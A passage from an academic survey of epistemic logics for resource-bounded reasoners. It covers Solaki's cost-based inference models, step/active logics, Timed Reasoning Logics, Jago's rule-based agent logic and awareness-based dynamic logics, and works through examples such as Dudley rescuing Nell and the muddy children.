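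A colleague then remarks that John got fish this time. After the upgrade, the waiter's most plausible world is one where Jack has the vegan dish and John the fish. The waiter still has no belief about Jill until he applies modus ponens and concludes that she ordered the meat. His inference overcomes the stereotype, but the model represents only the gap that the stereotype left in his beliefs. It contains no sentence stating that friends of activists eat as activists do, and it would be the same for a waiter who was merely distracted.

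Slow thinking does not always correct fast thinking. In the anchoring example, a shopper sees a smartphone on sale for 1,100, with a tag giving its original price as 1,200. An upgrade makes her believe both figures, and she then infers by modus ponens that the phone is a bargain. She reasons correctly, but from a premise she took from the tag without checking. This describes a common sales trick well, but it is a less convincing model of anchoring. The shopper thinks the tag states the market price and believes it, whereas people's estimates move towards an anchor even when they can see that it is arbitrary and irrelevant.

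### When the agent cannot pay

Another example in the 2019 paper uses the inference for which Rasmussen had an axiomatic proof. An agent knows ¬¬φ and φ → ψ and tries to infer φ ∧ ψ. Her capacity is (5, 10). Removing the double negation costs (3, 1) and gives her φ, leaving (2, 9). Modus ponens costs (2, 2) and gives her ψ, leaving (0, 7). She now knows both φ and ψ, but conjoining them costs (2, 2), and she has no time left. By Rasmussen's theorem, she could complete the derivation whatever her capacity.

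In both the 2019 and 2022 models, she cannot apply conjunction introduction (CI), but for different reasons. In 2019, every entry of a capacity must be zero or a positive whole number. Subtracting (2, 2) from (0, 7) would give a negative entry, so the inference leads to no model and ⟨CI⟩φ is false for every φ. In 2022, capacities may be negative, so the subtraction always yields a model. Solaki must therefore include the condition cp ≥ c<sub>ρ</sub> in the clause for ⟨ρ⟩φ.

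Both methods prevent the inference, but the explicit test also lets us say why it failed. In the 2022 paper, the formulas cp ≥ c<sub>ρ</sub> and Aρ distinguish an agent who lacks the resources from one who lacks the rule. The language of the 2019 paper has neither formula, but its agents have every rule that the language mentions, so we can still express a lack of resources with ¬⟨ρ⟩φ, where φ is a tautology.

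The 2022 version also gives each inference only one possible result, which simplifies the proof system. Under one of its reduction axioms, ¬φ is true after an inference exactly when the agent can make the inference and φ is not true after it. This axiom fails in the 2019 model because Jill, for example, may or may not know m after applying modus ponens.

Solaki and colleagues also prove that an agent who can derive each of several premises can derive whatever follows from them by going through all the derivations in turn, provided she has enough capacity for the whole series. For example, an agent with capacity (5, 5) may be able to derive either of two premises that each require (3, 3), but not both. Apart from this condition on capacity, the result resembles Bjerring and Skipper's theorem.

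An agent who has run out of time in the 2019 model can still receive upgrades, because they cost nothing. She still accepts what she hears but can no longer work out what follows from it. This agrees with Kahneman's observation that people fall back on fast thinking when tired. It is also more plausible than the 2022 paper's treatment of announcements as effortful, which makes them impossible when the agent is exhausted.

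### An "ought" that implies "can"

Defenders of standard epistemic logic often say that it describes how people ought to reason, not how they do. Solaki and colleagues want their logic to be normative too, but they accept that "ought" implies "can": nobody is obliged to do what she can't. On their view, a finite person isn't obliged to believe all the consequences of her beliefs, but she ought to reason as far as her time, memory and other resources allow. Their motto is "Be rational until, ceteris paribus, you run out of cognitive steam." The phrase "ceteris paribus" ("other things being equal") allows for situations where something else matters more than reasoning further, such as crossing a busy street safely.

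The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in 1981 that mistakes in reasoning experiments do not show that people are unable to reason correctly, just as slips of the tongue do not show that a speaker doesn't know the language. Solaki answers that slips should be random, whereas the same people tend to do badly on different reasoning tasks. This is good evidence that the mistakes are not just due to momentary distraction, though it does not show whether those people lack the rules or the resources to apply them.

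Another worry is that if we adjust the norm to what people manage, we can no longer criticise anyone. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy of thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely, but it is still irrational. In response, the thesis compares the norm to an exam. A teacher considers how much time the students have and whether they may use their books, and does not ask them to prove Goldbach's conjecture. She can still mark them down for failing a standard exercise.

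The comparison is fair, and the model does allow criticism of a reasoner. If someone doing the selection task has modus tollens available and enough capacity to use it, she should turn over the 7 card, no matter how many others don't.

The logic itself, however, expresses only the "can". The formula ⟨ρ⟩□φ means that the agent can come to know φ by applying ρ, but no formula expresses that she should. Jill breaks no rule of the logic if she uses all her capacity to confirm repeatedly that the surgery is safe. Reasoning until the resources run out is also a poor policy, as Solaki recognises elsewhere in asking why anyone should waste time deriving p ∧ p from p. A full norm would need to specify which conclusions are worth the resources needed to reach them. The model can establish that an agent is not to blame for missing a conclusion that no sequence of inferences within her capacity would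 have given her.

The model is closer to a theory of when failing to draw an inference is excusable than to a description of performance. The costs determine which failures count as excusable. As a description, the model would leave out too much, because it does not predict which rule a person will try or how often she will succeed, and its slow thinkers never make an invalid inference.

If we give modus tollens a high cost because people fail to apply it, and then excuse them because it was too costly for them, we could excuse any failure in the same way. To avoid this circularity, we would have to estimate costs from one set of tasks and judge people on another. That requires difficulty to carry over from task to task, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) point to discrepancies between results from the selection task and results from tasks that ask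 people directly what follows from a conditional. A cost for modus tollens taken from Marcus and Rips's experiment might therefore be the wrong one for deciding whether Wason's participants could have done better.

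## Logics in which conclusions take time to reach

In Solaki's models, time is a resource that the agent uses up by reasoning, and nothing else happens while she thinks. But in practice trains leave and other people act while someone is still reasoning, so a correct conclusion can come too late. Another family of logics represents this with a clock. On each tick, or cycle, the agent applies one inference rule or every rule she can, and the logic records the cycle in which she reaches each conclusion. She may eventually work out remote consequences of her beliefs, but at any given cycle she has worked out only some of what follows from them.

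### A reasoner who knows what time it is

The approach began in artificial intelligence. Drapkin and Perlis proposed in *Step-Logics* (1986) that a logic of common sense should study the steps of reasoning at a given time instead of all the conclusions ever reached. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990), Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare the usual approach to a tray into which finished theorems drop. Logicians ask whether a sentence ends up in the tray, but not when.

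Step logic describes the agent's beliefs at each cycle instead. She has none at cycle 0. At any later cycle she may receive a finite set of observations, and she also draws every conclusion that her rules allow from her beliefs at the cycle before. The most elaborate version has seven rules:

1. At cycle i, the agent believes Now(i), which means that the time is i.
2. She believes whatever she observes at cycle i.
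3. If she believes φ and φ → ψ at cycle i, she believes ψ at cycle i + 1.
4. The same holds for general conditionals, so P(a) and ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)) give her Q(a) one cycle later.
5. If φ is part of a sentence she believes at cycle i, but she does not believe φ itself, then at cycle i + 1 she believes ¬K(i, φ), which means that she did not believe φ at cycle i.
6. If she believes both φ and ¬φ at cycle i, then at cycle i + 1 she believes Contra(i, φ, ¬φ), which records the contradiction.
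7. She keeps all her other beliefs from one cycle to the next, except for clock readings and any pair of sentences that she has just recorded as contradictory.

Rule 5 lets the agent learn that she does not believe a sentence, but only one cycle later. If she added "I do not believe φ" to her beliefs at cycle i, she would change the set of beliefs she was describing. She also could not record every sentence she does not believe, because there are infinitely many and she can hold only finitely many beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis therefore let her look back one cycle, and only at sentences that occur inside her beliefs. They regard these as the sentences she is aware of. This set changes as she reasons, unlike awareness sets that a modeller writes by hand.

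### Saving Nell in time

Step logics later became known as active logics. According to *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, they were originally designed in part for reasoning about approaching deadlines. In the standard example, Dudley must rescue Nell from an oncoming train, and the longer he plans, the less time he has to act. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis left the problem for later work, but their rules are enough for a small version of it.

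Let s be "Nell is screaming", w "a whistle is blowing", h "Nell needs help", r "a train is coming", n "Nell is tied to the track" and d "Nell is in danger". At cycle 1 Dudley receives s and w, together with the conditionals s → h, w → r, h → n and r → (n → d). He must set off by cycle 5 to arrive before the train. Let g be "I should set off". His last belief is the rule

∀x[(Now(x) ∧ Early(x) ∧ d) → g]

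where Early(x) is on his list for cycles 1 to 4 only. The limit is 4 because whatever he infers from the clock reading at cycle 4 arrives at cycle 5. Leaving out his beliefs about his own ignorance, he reasons as follows.

| Cycle | Clock | New beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1) | s, w, the conditionals and the deadline rule |
| 2 | Now(2) | h, r |
| 3 | Now(3) | n, n → d |
| 4 | Now(4) | d |
| 5 | Now(5) | g |

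Dudley sets off at the last possible moment. If his fourth conditional had been n → (r → d), which is logically equivalent to r → (n → d), he could not have used it until he had derived n at cycle 3. He would then have r → d at cycle 4 and d at cycle 5, but Early(5) is not on his list, so he would never conclude that he should set off. In a standard logic of knowledge, replacing a belief with a logically equivalent one would not change his conclusions.

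The example also shows why clock readings must expire. If Dudley still believed Now(4) at cycle 5, the slower version of him would combine it with d and set off at cycle 6, which is too late.

### Living with a contradiction

An agent whose beliefs are closed under classical consequence believes everything as soon as she believes both φ and ¬φ. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted their agents to notice contradictions and recover from them, because people make assumptions that later turn out to be false.

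Their main example comes from Robert Moore. A man reasons that if he had a brother he would know it, and since he doesn't know that he has one, he must not. With b for "I have a brother", his assumption is

∀x[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x − 1, b)) → ¬b]

If he has no other relevant information, he notices at cycle 2 that he did not believe b at cycle 1, and he concludes ¬b at cycle 3. The case is harder if he also has evidence for b that he has not yet used. Let p be "my parents have two sons", and suppose he believes p and p → b from the start.

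| Cycle | What changes | Beliefs about b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | he receives p, p → b and the assumption | neither |
| 2 | he infers b, and notes that he did not believe it at cycle 1 | b |
| 3 | the assumption gives him ¬b | b and ¬b |
| 4 | he records the contradiction | b and ¬b |
| 5 | he drops both sentences, but infers b again | b |

At cycle 5, modus ponens restores b because he still has p and p → b. He cannot restore ¬b, because that would require him to have been ignorant of b at cycle 3, when he already believed it. He therefore keeps b and loses ¬b, which rested on an out-of-date report of his ignorance.

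This solution depends on one of the two beliefs resting on old information. Suppose that he also believes q and q → ¬b. He then infers both b and ¬b again at every cycle, however often he drops them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis note that in such a case the agent would have to question the premises. They call a step logic self-stabilising if its agent always returns to consistency, and stays there, after receiving finitely many observations. They conjecture that there is a powerful and natural class of such logics. The example with q shows that the seven rules above do not define a self-stabilising logic.

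The solution also depends on how the assumption is written. If we replace it with the equivalent ∀x[Now(x) → (¬K(x − 1, b) → ¬b)], he can apply it using only the clock reading and store ¬K(1, b) → ¬b. This sentence no longer mentions the present time, so he keeps it. It remains true that he did not believe b at cycle 1, so he goes on inferring ¬b. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the problem of the dangling time parameter, and they had no general solution. Dudley's conclusion g has a similar defect, since long after the train has passed he will still believe that he should set off.

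To give these sets of beliefs a meaning, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis define models in which all the beliefs at each cycle are true together. They prove that an agent remains consistent if her observations are logical truths that do not mention the current time. But the man with the brother has no such model, since b and ¬b cannot both be true at cycle 3. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2007) return to this problem in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*. John Grant, Sarit Kraus and Perlis had earlier supplied axioms and models, but Jago (2006), in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, objects that some of those models contain beliefs that the agent never derived.

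### Timed Reasoning Logics

Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mark Whitsey avoided this difficulty in 2004 by building the semantics from the agent's list of sentences alone. Their Timed Reasoning Logics (TRL) describe rule-based agents, which are programs that store facts and apply rules of the form φ₁, …, φ<sub>k</sub> ⇒ ψ to them. A rule is ready when the agent's beliefs include all its premises but not its conclusion, and the agent fires the rule by adding the conclusion to its beliefs.

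A formula of the logic consists of a label and a sentence. With a single agent the label is just a time, so t:φ means that the agent believes φ at cycle t. With several agents, the label also names the agent. A model for one agent has three parts:

- a function obs that gives the finite set of sentences she observes at each cycle
- a function inf that takes any finite set of beliefs to the finite set she retains or infers from it
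- a sequence of belief states m₀, m₁, m₂, …, where m₀ = obs(0) and m<sub>t+1</sub> = inf(m<sub>t</sub>) ∪ obs(t + 1).

Belief then has the simplest possible clause:

M ⊨ t:φ if and only if φ is in m<sub>t</sub>

The agent's beliefs at cycle t are exactly the formulas on her list for that cycle, so there is no relation R and there are no other worlds to check. If the list contains p and p → q but not q, she doesn't believe q yet, and whether she will believe it at the next cycle depends on inf. The formula 4:¬d means that at cycle 4 she believes Nell is not in danger. If she has no view at that cycle on whether Nell is in danger, both 4:d and 4:¬d are false.

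In TRL, the label is part of the modeller's description of the agent, whereas in active logic Now(t) is one of the agent's own beliefs. An agent in TRL may therefore reason on schedule without knowing what time it is. A modeller who wants the agent to know the time can include Now(t) among the agent's observations at cycle t and have inf drop the previous time reading.

### Every rule at once, or one at a time

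The function inf contains all of the agent's reasoning, including how she chooses between rules. In TRL(STEP) she fires every ready rule at each cycle, as in step logic:

inf(m) = m together with the conclusion of every rule in m whose premises are all in m

In TRL(CLIPS) the agent fires only one rule at a time, even when several are ready. CLIPS, a widely used tool for building rule-based programs, chooses among ready rules using a conflict-resolution strategy. Programmers can assign priorities, and among rules of equal priority the default is to prefer the one that became ready most recently. To follow this strategy, the agent must record each fact and when it arrived.

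Suppose two versions of Dudley have the same four rules, all of equal priority:

- R1: s ⇒ h
- R2: w ⇒ r
- R3: h ⇒ n
- R4: n, r ⇒ d

Both observe s and w at cycle 1. If two rules become ready at the same time, the CLIPS version takes the one with the lower number.

| Cycle | Facts believed in TRL(STEP) | Facts believed in TRL(CLIPS) | Ready rules in TRL(CLIPS), next to fire first |
|---|---|---|---|
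| 1 | s, w | s, w | R1, R2 |
| 2 | s, w, h, r | s, w, h | R3, R2 |
| 3 | s, w, h, r, n | s, w, h, n | R2 |
| 4 | s, w, h, r, n, d | s, w, h, n, r | R4 |
| 5 | s, w, h, r, n, d | s, w, h, n, r, d | none |

Both versions make the same four inferences and end with the same beliefs. But in the STEP version he makes two inferences in his first cycle of reasoning and believes d at cycle 4, just in time to use the deadline rule. In the CLIPS version he finishes reasoning about Nell before he attends to the whistle, so he reaches d at cycle 5, too late to use the rule, and leaves her on the track.

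No other order would have helped him, since the conclusion requires four inferences and he makes one per cycle. The order does affect what he believes in the meantime. If he fired the oldest ready rule first, he would infer h, r, n and d in that order. At cycle 3 he would know that a train was coming, but not that Nell was tied to the track. This matters if he has to decide at cycle 3 whether to step off the track himself. *Modelling communicating agents in timed reasoning logics* makes the general point that an agent's strategy affects which information she can take into account when she has to decide.

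### Why these logics are decidable

The same paper proves completeness and decidability for TRL in general. We can see why the results hold by starting with TRL(STEP). Let Γ be a collection of labelled sentences with finitely many for each cycle, such as Dudley's observations and rules. Three proof rules are enough:

- write down any member of Γ
- from t:φ, infer (t + 1):φ
- from t:φ₁, …, t:φ<sub>k</sub> and t:(φ₁, …, φ<sub>k</sub> ⇒ ψ), infer (t + 1):ψ.

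The rules are sound because an agent who fires every ready rule and forgets nothing behaves as the last two rules describe. To prove completeness, we use an agent who observes exactly the sentences in Γ, each at the cycle given by its label. By induction on t, her beliefs at cycle t are exactly the sentences φ for which we can derive t:φ from Γ. If we cannot derive t:φ, she satisfies everything in Γ without believing φ at t, so t:φ does not follow from Γ.

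The argument also gives a method for deciding whether t:φ follows from Γ. We compute the agent's belief states one by one up to cycle t and check whether φ is in the last one. Every state is finite, so the procedure always ends.

In TRL(CLIPS), extra observations can delay a conclusion because the agent fires only one rule at a time, whereas an agent who fires every rule still reaches each conclusion at the same cycle. If a dog barks at cycle 3 and the CLIPS version of Dudley has a rule about barking dogs, he fires that rule before R2 and reaches d one cycle later than in the table. So 5:d follows from his observations only if we add that he observes nothing else. Once we fix his strategy and all his observations, he has only one possible sequence of belief states, which we can compute as before.

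These results concern beliefs at a particular cycle. Determining whether an agent will ever believe φ may be much harder. With finitely many rules like R1 to R4, we can wait until no rule is ready. But rules that do arithmetic may keep producing new numbers forever. Such rules can simulate any computer program, so no general method can predict whether the agent will ever believe a given sentence.

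### Reading beliefs off a machine

In these logics an agent believes whatever is on her list. In *A logic of situated resource-bounded agents* (2009), Alechina and Logan propose determining which sentences are on the list by translating the agent's internal state. Their logic covers what simple agents observe, believe, want and do, and it too is complete and decidable.

Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* (2010), summarise the method. A state of the whole system consists of a local state for each agent and a state of the environment, which is an ordinary possible world. A local state consists of finitely many memory locations, each holding one of finitely many values. The modeller fixes a translation from these values into atomic sentences and their negations. An agent believes p in a state if and only if the translation of its local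 state contains p.

Suppose one location holds the output of a temperature sensor, a whole number from −50 to 50. If the value is 20, we can say the agent believes it is 20 degrees outside. We could also translate every value above 20 as "it is warm". The translation does not depend on the real temperature, so a faulty sensor gives the agent a false belief. Two sensors that disagree may give her contradictory beliefs, and a sensor with no reading gives her no belief about the temperature.

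Possible-worlds models of computer systems also include local states, but they define an agent as knowing whatever is true in every state of the system where her local state is the same. Alechina and Logan object that this credits her with information she does not have. If her current local state occurs in only one state of the system, and only one state can come next, then by this definition she knows exactly what will happen next, even if nothing in her memory is about the future.

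As the agent computes, the system moves from state to state, and her beliefs change with the contents of her memory. A modeller may still want to skip the intermediate states and treat her beliefs as closed under her own rules. According to Alechina and Logan, this is safe only if the rules are the ones her program really uses and the program finishes quickly compared with the intervals at which we examine it. If the program never finishes and we examine it every ten minutes, we can ascribe to the agent whatever it derives in ten minutes. Otherwise it is safest to represent each inference as a separate transition.

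### What an agent can and must conclude

Jago takes this last option in his logic of rule-based agents. A model is a graph whose nodes are belief states, and each arrow represents one cycle of reasoning. For every rule that is ready in a state, an arrow leads to a state with the same beliefs plus that rule's conclusion. If no rule is ready, the arrows lead only to states with the same beliefs. There are no other arrows, and the agent's rules never change.

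TRL gives each state a single successor, because the strategy determines what the agent does next. In Jago's models a state may have several successors, so we can distinguish what the agent can conclude by a certain time from what the agent is bound to conclude. Jago uses a diamond and a box for this, but the box already stands for revisable knowledge here, so we write ⟨c⟩φ for "φ is true after some possible next cycle" and [c]φ for "φ is true after every possible next cycle".

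In Jago's example, a shop's program has two rules. Customers who have spent more than 1,000 are premium customers, and premium customers get 10% off every product. The program starts with the facts that Jones has spent more than 1,000 and that the shop sells an iBook and sunglasses. In the first cycle it can only infer that Jones is a premium customer. In the second it infers the discount on one product, and in the third the discount on the other. It can therefore infer the iBook discount in two cycles, and it always does so within three. If i is the sentence that Jones gets a discount on the iBook, then ⟨c⟩⟨c⟩Bi and [c][c][c]Bi are both true at the start, but [c][c]Bi is false.

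We can apply the same distinction to Dudley. Starting from his observations, he can infer in one cycle that a train is coming, but he may take three if he thinks about Nell first. Inferring d takes four cycles in any order, because he needs all four rules. If we gave him an irrelevant rule that was also ready, he could still reach d in four cycles but might take five.

Jago proves that the choice of which rule to fire affects only timing. Suppose an agent could make either of two series of choices, equally long and starting from the same state. Whichever she makes, she can go on to reach the same beliefs, because she never gives up a belief and can still fire the rules she passed over. This property, which Jago calls belief convergence, depends on agents being unable to change their minds. Jago considers adding rules that make an agent delete a fact, and notes that the order of firing would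 then matter.

The designer of such a program may want to know whether any starting beliefs would make a given formula true, such as one that describes an unwanted outcome. Jago proves that this is decidable. If the program's rules have k different conclusions, it can gain at most k new beliefs and must stop within k cycles. Jago infers that a search need only consider models with at most k<sup>k</sup> states, which is 256 for four conclusions and ten billion for ten. For a fixed program this bound is a constant, and the problem is NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. If the program is part of the input, Jago shows that the problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially.

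### How much work fits into a cycle

How much an agent does in one cycle depends on its architecture, although the cycle seems a natural unit for measuring the effort of inference. The two versions of Dudley made the same inferences, but the first took three cycles and the second took four. The first was not necessarily faster in seconds, because he did more in one of his cycles. To convert cycles into seconds, we would need to know what machine Dudley runs on.

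An agent who fires every ready rule may do an enormous amount of work in one cycle. Suppose she starts with p and q and has a rule for conjoining any two of her beliefs, including a belief with itself. She has 6 beliefs after one cycle, 38 after two, 1,446 after three and more than two million after four. Each belief state is finite, as TRL requires, but no physical reasoner could keep to this schedule. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted the set of beliefs to be small as well as finite, and they report that so many theorems accumulated in their simplest system that their IBM PC-AT slowed severely at a very early cycle.

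Firing one rule at a time limits the number of new beliefs, but not the work of choosing which to add. If Jago's shop had a thousand premium customers and a thousand products, the discount rule would have a million instances ready to fire. A program that fired them all at once would gain a million beliefs in a single cycle. Firing them one at a time would take a million cycles, and the program would still have to select from a million candidates at the start. The logic counts one cycle for each selection, however many candidates there are.

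Giving every inference one cycle also makes all inferences equally hard, although people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. A modeller could add intermediate steps so that the harder rule takes two or three cycles. This assigns the rules costs in time alone, and it requires the same evidence about human reasoning as Solaki's costs. But the agent has no limited supply of time that reasoning uses up. Dudley can think for as long as he likes, and only the train's arrival limits how much of his thinking is useful. Modelling limits on his memory, or on the messages he can exchange with others, requires further additions to these logics.

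Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and their co-authors make a different objection, that a list of sentences represents knowledge without modelling it, and that we learn little from studying such structures. Alechina and Logan deliberately give their belief operator no interesting logic, because they think the properties of an agent's beliefs should come from her architecture and program, not from the meaning of the word "believes". Jago's convergence theorem gives them some support, since it is an interesting result about belief that follows from how the agent reasons.

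This seems to me the right answer for computer programs. If a rule has the premise p ∧ q and the program has stored only q ∧ p, the rule will not fire, and a logic that credited the program with both would predict its behaviour wrongly. But a person who tells you that it is cold and wet plainly also believes, at the same time, that it is wet and cold. We also have no way to translate the contents of her memory into sentences. For human reasoners, a list of stored sentences is therefore a hypothesis about how the mind works, whereas we can read a program's stored sentences directly from its memory.

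## Dynamic epistemic logic with explicit beliefs instead of impossible worlds

Timed Reasoning Logics use a list of the agent's sentences and no worlds, but a model can have both. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, used ordinary possible worlds to model an agent's implicit beliefs, which are closed under logical consequence, and an awareness set to select the ones she holds explicitly. Later dynamic logics let her change the selection by reasoning, also without using impossible worlds.

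### A filter on implied beliefs

If A(w) is the agent's awareness set at w and Eφ stands for "the agent explicitly believes φ", the clause is

M, w ⊨ Eφ if and only if φ is in A(w), and M, u ⊨ φ for every u with wRu

The second condition is the usual one for belief, so the list can only remove beliefs. *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* calls this the strong awareness approach. The clause doesn't specify what it means to be aware of a sentence, which could be having all the concepts in it, being able to work out whether it is true, or being able to do so within a certain time. In the journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), Fagin and Halpern stressed that omniscience has several sources. They also proposed a separate logic of local reasoning, in which an agent is a society of minds whose clusters of beliefs may contradict each other.

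Suppose awareness means having the concepts, so that A(w) contains every sentence built from certain atomic sentences. Then Eφ and E(φ → ψ) imply Eψ. ψ is true at every world the agent considers possible, because φ and φ → ψ are, and ψ is in A(w), because all its atomic sentences occur in φ → ψ, which is in A(w). William III therefore has no beliefs about nuclear war, but he is logically omniscient about everything for which he has the concepts. The muddy child has all the concepts she needs, so she already believes that she is muddy.

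If awareness means something more demanding, the child's list can contain p ("b said no") and p → q but not q ("I am muddy"). The modeller must then update the list by hand as the child reasons, and the definition does not determine whether the next list includes q, still lacks it or has lost p. Requiring the list to be closed under the child's rules would cause the same collapse as closure under single steps.

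Part of the difficulty is that the word "aware" is ambiguous. In *Awareness of and awareness that*, Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada distinguish entertaining a sentence from acknowledging that it is true. The child is aware of the sentence "I am muddy" but not yet aware that it is true. To model her inference, we need a list of the sentences she has accepted and a way to add to it as she reasons.

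### Inference as an addition to the list

Velázquez Quesada (2011), in *Small steps in dynamics of information*, attaches two sets to each possible world w. L(w) lists the propositional sentences that the agent has accepted as true, and ℛ(w) contains the inference rules she can apply, which have the same form as in Solaki's models. When the list represents knowledge, three conditions apply:

- R is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.
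- Every sentence in L(w) is true at w and is also on the list at every world the agent cannot tell from w.
- Every rule in ℛ(w) preserves truth at w and is also available at every world she cannot tell from w.

Eφ now means that φ is in L(w). The definition need not also require φ to be true at every world she cannot rule out, because the second condition guarantees that. K stands for implicit knowledge, which is still logically omniscient.

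Applying a rule ρ changes only the lists. Wherever ρ is available and all its premises are on the list, the conclusion joins them. With M<sup>ρ</sup> for the resulting model, the clause is

M, w ⊨ ⟨ρ⟩φ if and only if ρ is in ℛ(w), every premise of ρ is in L(w), and M<sup>ρ</sup>, w ⊨ φ

After b's answer, the muddy child needs only one world in her model, the actual one. Suppose she has explicitly accepted ¬q → ¬p and p, and has the rules of transposition and modus ponens.

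| Stage | Her list | Eq | Kq |
|---|---|---|---|
| After b's answer | ¬q → ¬p, p | false | true |
| After transposition | ¬q → ¬p, p, p → q | false | true |
| After modus ponens | ¬q → ¬p, p, p → q, q | true | true |

Solaki's version of this argument needs three impossible worlds, and deleting the last impossible world in such a model makes the agent omniscient. Here an inference does not delete any worlds, so the child's model can have only one possible world even if she explicitly knows very little.

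Kq is true throughout. In general, an agent who can apply a rule already implicitly knows its conclusion. The premises are on her list at every world she cannot rule out, so they are true at all of those worlds, and the rule preserves truth at each. The inference only makes this knowledge explicit.

Duc and Jago had earlier represented inference by arrows between states within one model. The modeller then has to require that every arrow add the right conclusion and nothing else, and that there be an arrow wherever a rule is ready. Velázquez Quesada's operation has these properties by definition. It also makes it easier to combine inference with observation. An observation deletes worlds, as an announcement does, and adds the observed sentence to the list. That sentence may make another rule ready, and a model with fixed arrows would have no arrow for it.

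Velázquez Quesada illustrates the combination with Johan van Benthem's example of a waiter who brings one fish, one meat and one vegetarian dish to three people. There are six ways to distribute the dishes. The waiter asks who has the fish, and the answer leaves two. He then asks who has the meat, and the answer leaves one. He now knows implicitly who gets the vegetarian dish, and one inference makes this knowledge explicit, so he doesn't have to ask a third question.

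The proof system uses reduction axioms. Let Pre(ρ) mean that the agent has ρ and explicitly knows its premises. If ψ is the conclusion of ρ and χ is any other propositional sentence, then

- ⟨ρ⟩Eψ ↔ Pre(ρ)
- ⟨ρ⟩Eχ ↔ (Pre(ρ) ∧ Eχ)

Similar axioms for K and the connectives let us eliminate inferences from any formula, and the resulting system is sound and complete. Solaki obtains a complete system for impossible worlds by first translating the worlds into lists of sentences.

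An agent can also build new rules with an operation called cut, which joins two rules when the conclusion of one is a premise of the other. Cut turns the child's transposition and modus ponens into a single rule that leads from ¬q → ¬p and p straight to q. Rules here are particular instances, so the new rule helps only with the same two sentences, which makes cut a limited model of how practice shortens reasoning. The logic also doesn't measure effort, so it can't express how much the shortcut saves.

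### Working memory and background knowledge

Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016; journal version 2019) base the logic in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* on psychological theories of memory. Long-term memory holds an agent's background knowledge, such as that smoke coming out of a window means fire inside. Working memory holds her explicit beliefs, the ones that occupy her attention. If she sees smoke coming from a house, she can retrieve this knowledge from long-term memory and form the belief that there is a fire.

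The Dynamic Logic of Explicit Beliefs and Knowledge (DLEK) represents each explicit belief by a set of worlds instead of a sentence. A model for one agent has ordinary worlds with a valuation, a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation R, and for each world w a collection N(w) of sets of worlds. Each set in N(w) is a fact that the agent has in mind. Let ‖φ‖<sub>w</sub> be the set of worlds that she cannot tell from w and at which φ is true. Apart from the usual clauses for atomic sentences, ¬ and ∧, the truth conditions are

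- M, w ⊨ Kφ if and only if M, u ⊨ φ for every u with wRu
- M, w ⊨ Bφ if and only if ‖φ‖<sub>w</sub> is in N(w)
- M, w ⊨ [α]φ if and only if M<sup>α</sup>, w ⊨ φ

K stands for background knowledge, B for explicit belief, and α for a mental operation. N(w) contains only sets of worlds that the agent cannot distinguish from w, and N has the same value at all such worlds. There are four mental operations, which change only N.

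| Operation | Condition | Effect on N(w) |
|---|---|---|
| +φ, perceiving φ | none | adds ‖φ‖<sub>w</sub> |
| −φ, forgetting φ | none | removes ‖φ‖<sub>w</sub> |
| ⊢(φ, ψ), inferring ψ from φ | Bφ and K(φ → ψ) | adds ‖ψ‖<sub>w</sub> |
| ∩(φ, ψ), conjoining φ and ψ | Bφ and Bψ | adds ‖φ ∧ ψ‖<sub>w</sub> |

If the condition is not met, N(w) stays the same. Therefore, for propositional φ and ψ, an agent who believes φ and has φ → ψ as background knowledge will believe ψ after performing ⊢(φ, ψ), but need not believe it before.

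In an example from the paper, two robots, Anne and Bob, look after a person who signals to them with a coloured light. Red (r) means the person needs help (h), and green (g) means the person is resting and should not be disturbed (d). Anne knows the whole code, but Bob knows only what red means. When the light turns red, +r makes both robots believe r, but neither believes h until they perform the inference ⊢(r, h). If the light turns green, +g and ⊢(g, d) lead Anne to believe d. Bob tries the same inference but gains no new belief, because K(g → d) is false for him.

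The psychological account also includes storing, which moves information from working memory to long-term memory. Balbiani and colleagues leave modelling storing for later work, but suggest that storing an explicitly believed φ could restrict R to worlds where φ is true.

They prove completeness first for the part of the logic without operations. Its axioms are those of S5 for K, together with two that connect K and B:

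- (Bφ ∧ K(φ ↔ ψ)) → Bψ
- Bφ → KBφ

Reduction axioms then extend the result to all four operations. For example, if ψ is propositional, [+φ]Bψ is equivalent to Bψ ∨ K(φ ↔ ψ). After perceiving φ, the agent believes ψ if she already did, or if her background knowledge implies that φ and ψ are equivalent.

For one agent and no operations, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. If the formula is true in some model, we need to keep only the actual world and, for each false subformula Kψ, one world where ψ is false. For each pair of subformulas Bχ and Bθ of which only one is true, we also need a world where χ and θ differ in truth value. The number of worlds we keep grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. With two or more agents the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for standard epistemic logic with several agents. The full logic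 is decidable because the operations can be translated away, but the translation may make a formula exponentially longer. Balbiani and colleagues conjecture that a better method would need only polynomial memory.

### What sets of worlds cannot distinguish

The first of the two connecting axioms shows a serious drawback of representing beliefs as sets of worlds. If the agent's background knowledge makes two sentences equivalent, she believes both or neither. Before b answers, Solaki's muddy children model has two possible worlds, one where child a is muddy and b says no, and one where a is clean and b says yes. If a's background knowledge leaves just these two worlds open, then "b says no" and "a is muddy" are true at the same world. When a hears b say no, she adds the set containing only that world to her beliefs, and this is also the set for "a is muddy". She therefore believes that she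 is muddy as soon as she hears the answer, without any inference. The robots avoid this result only because their models include worlds where the person needs help but the light is not red.

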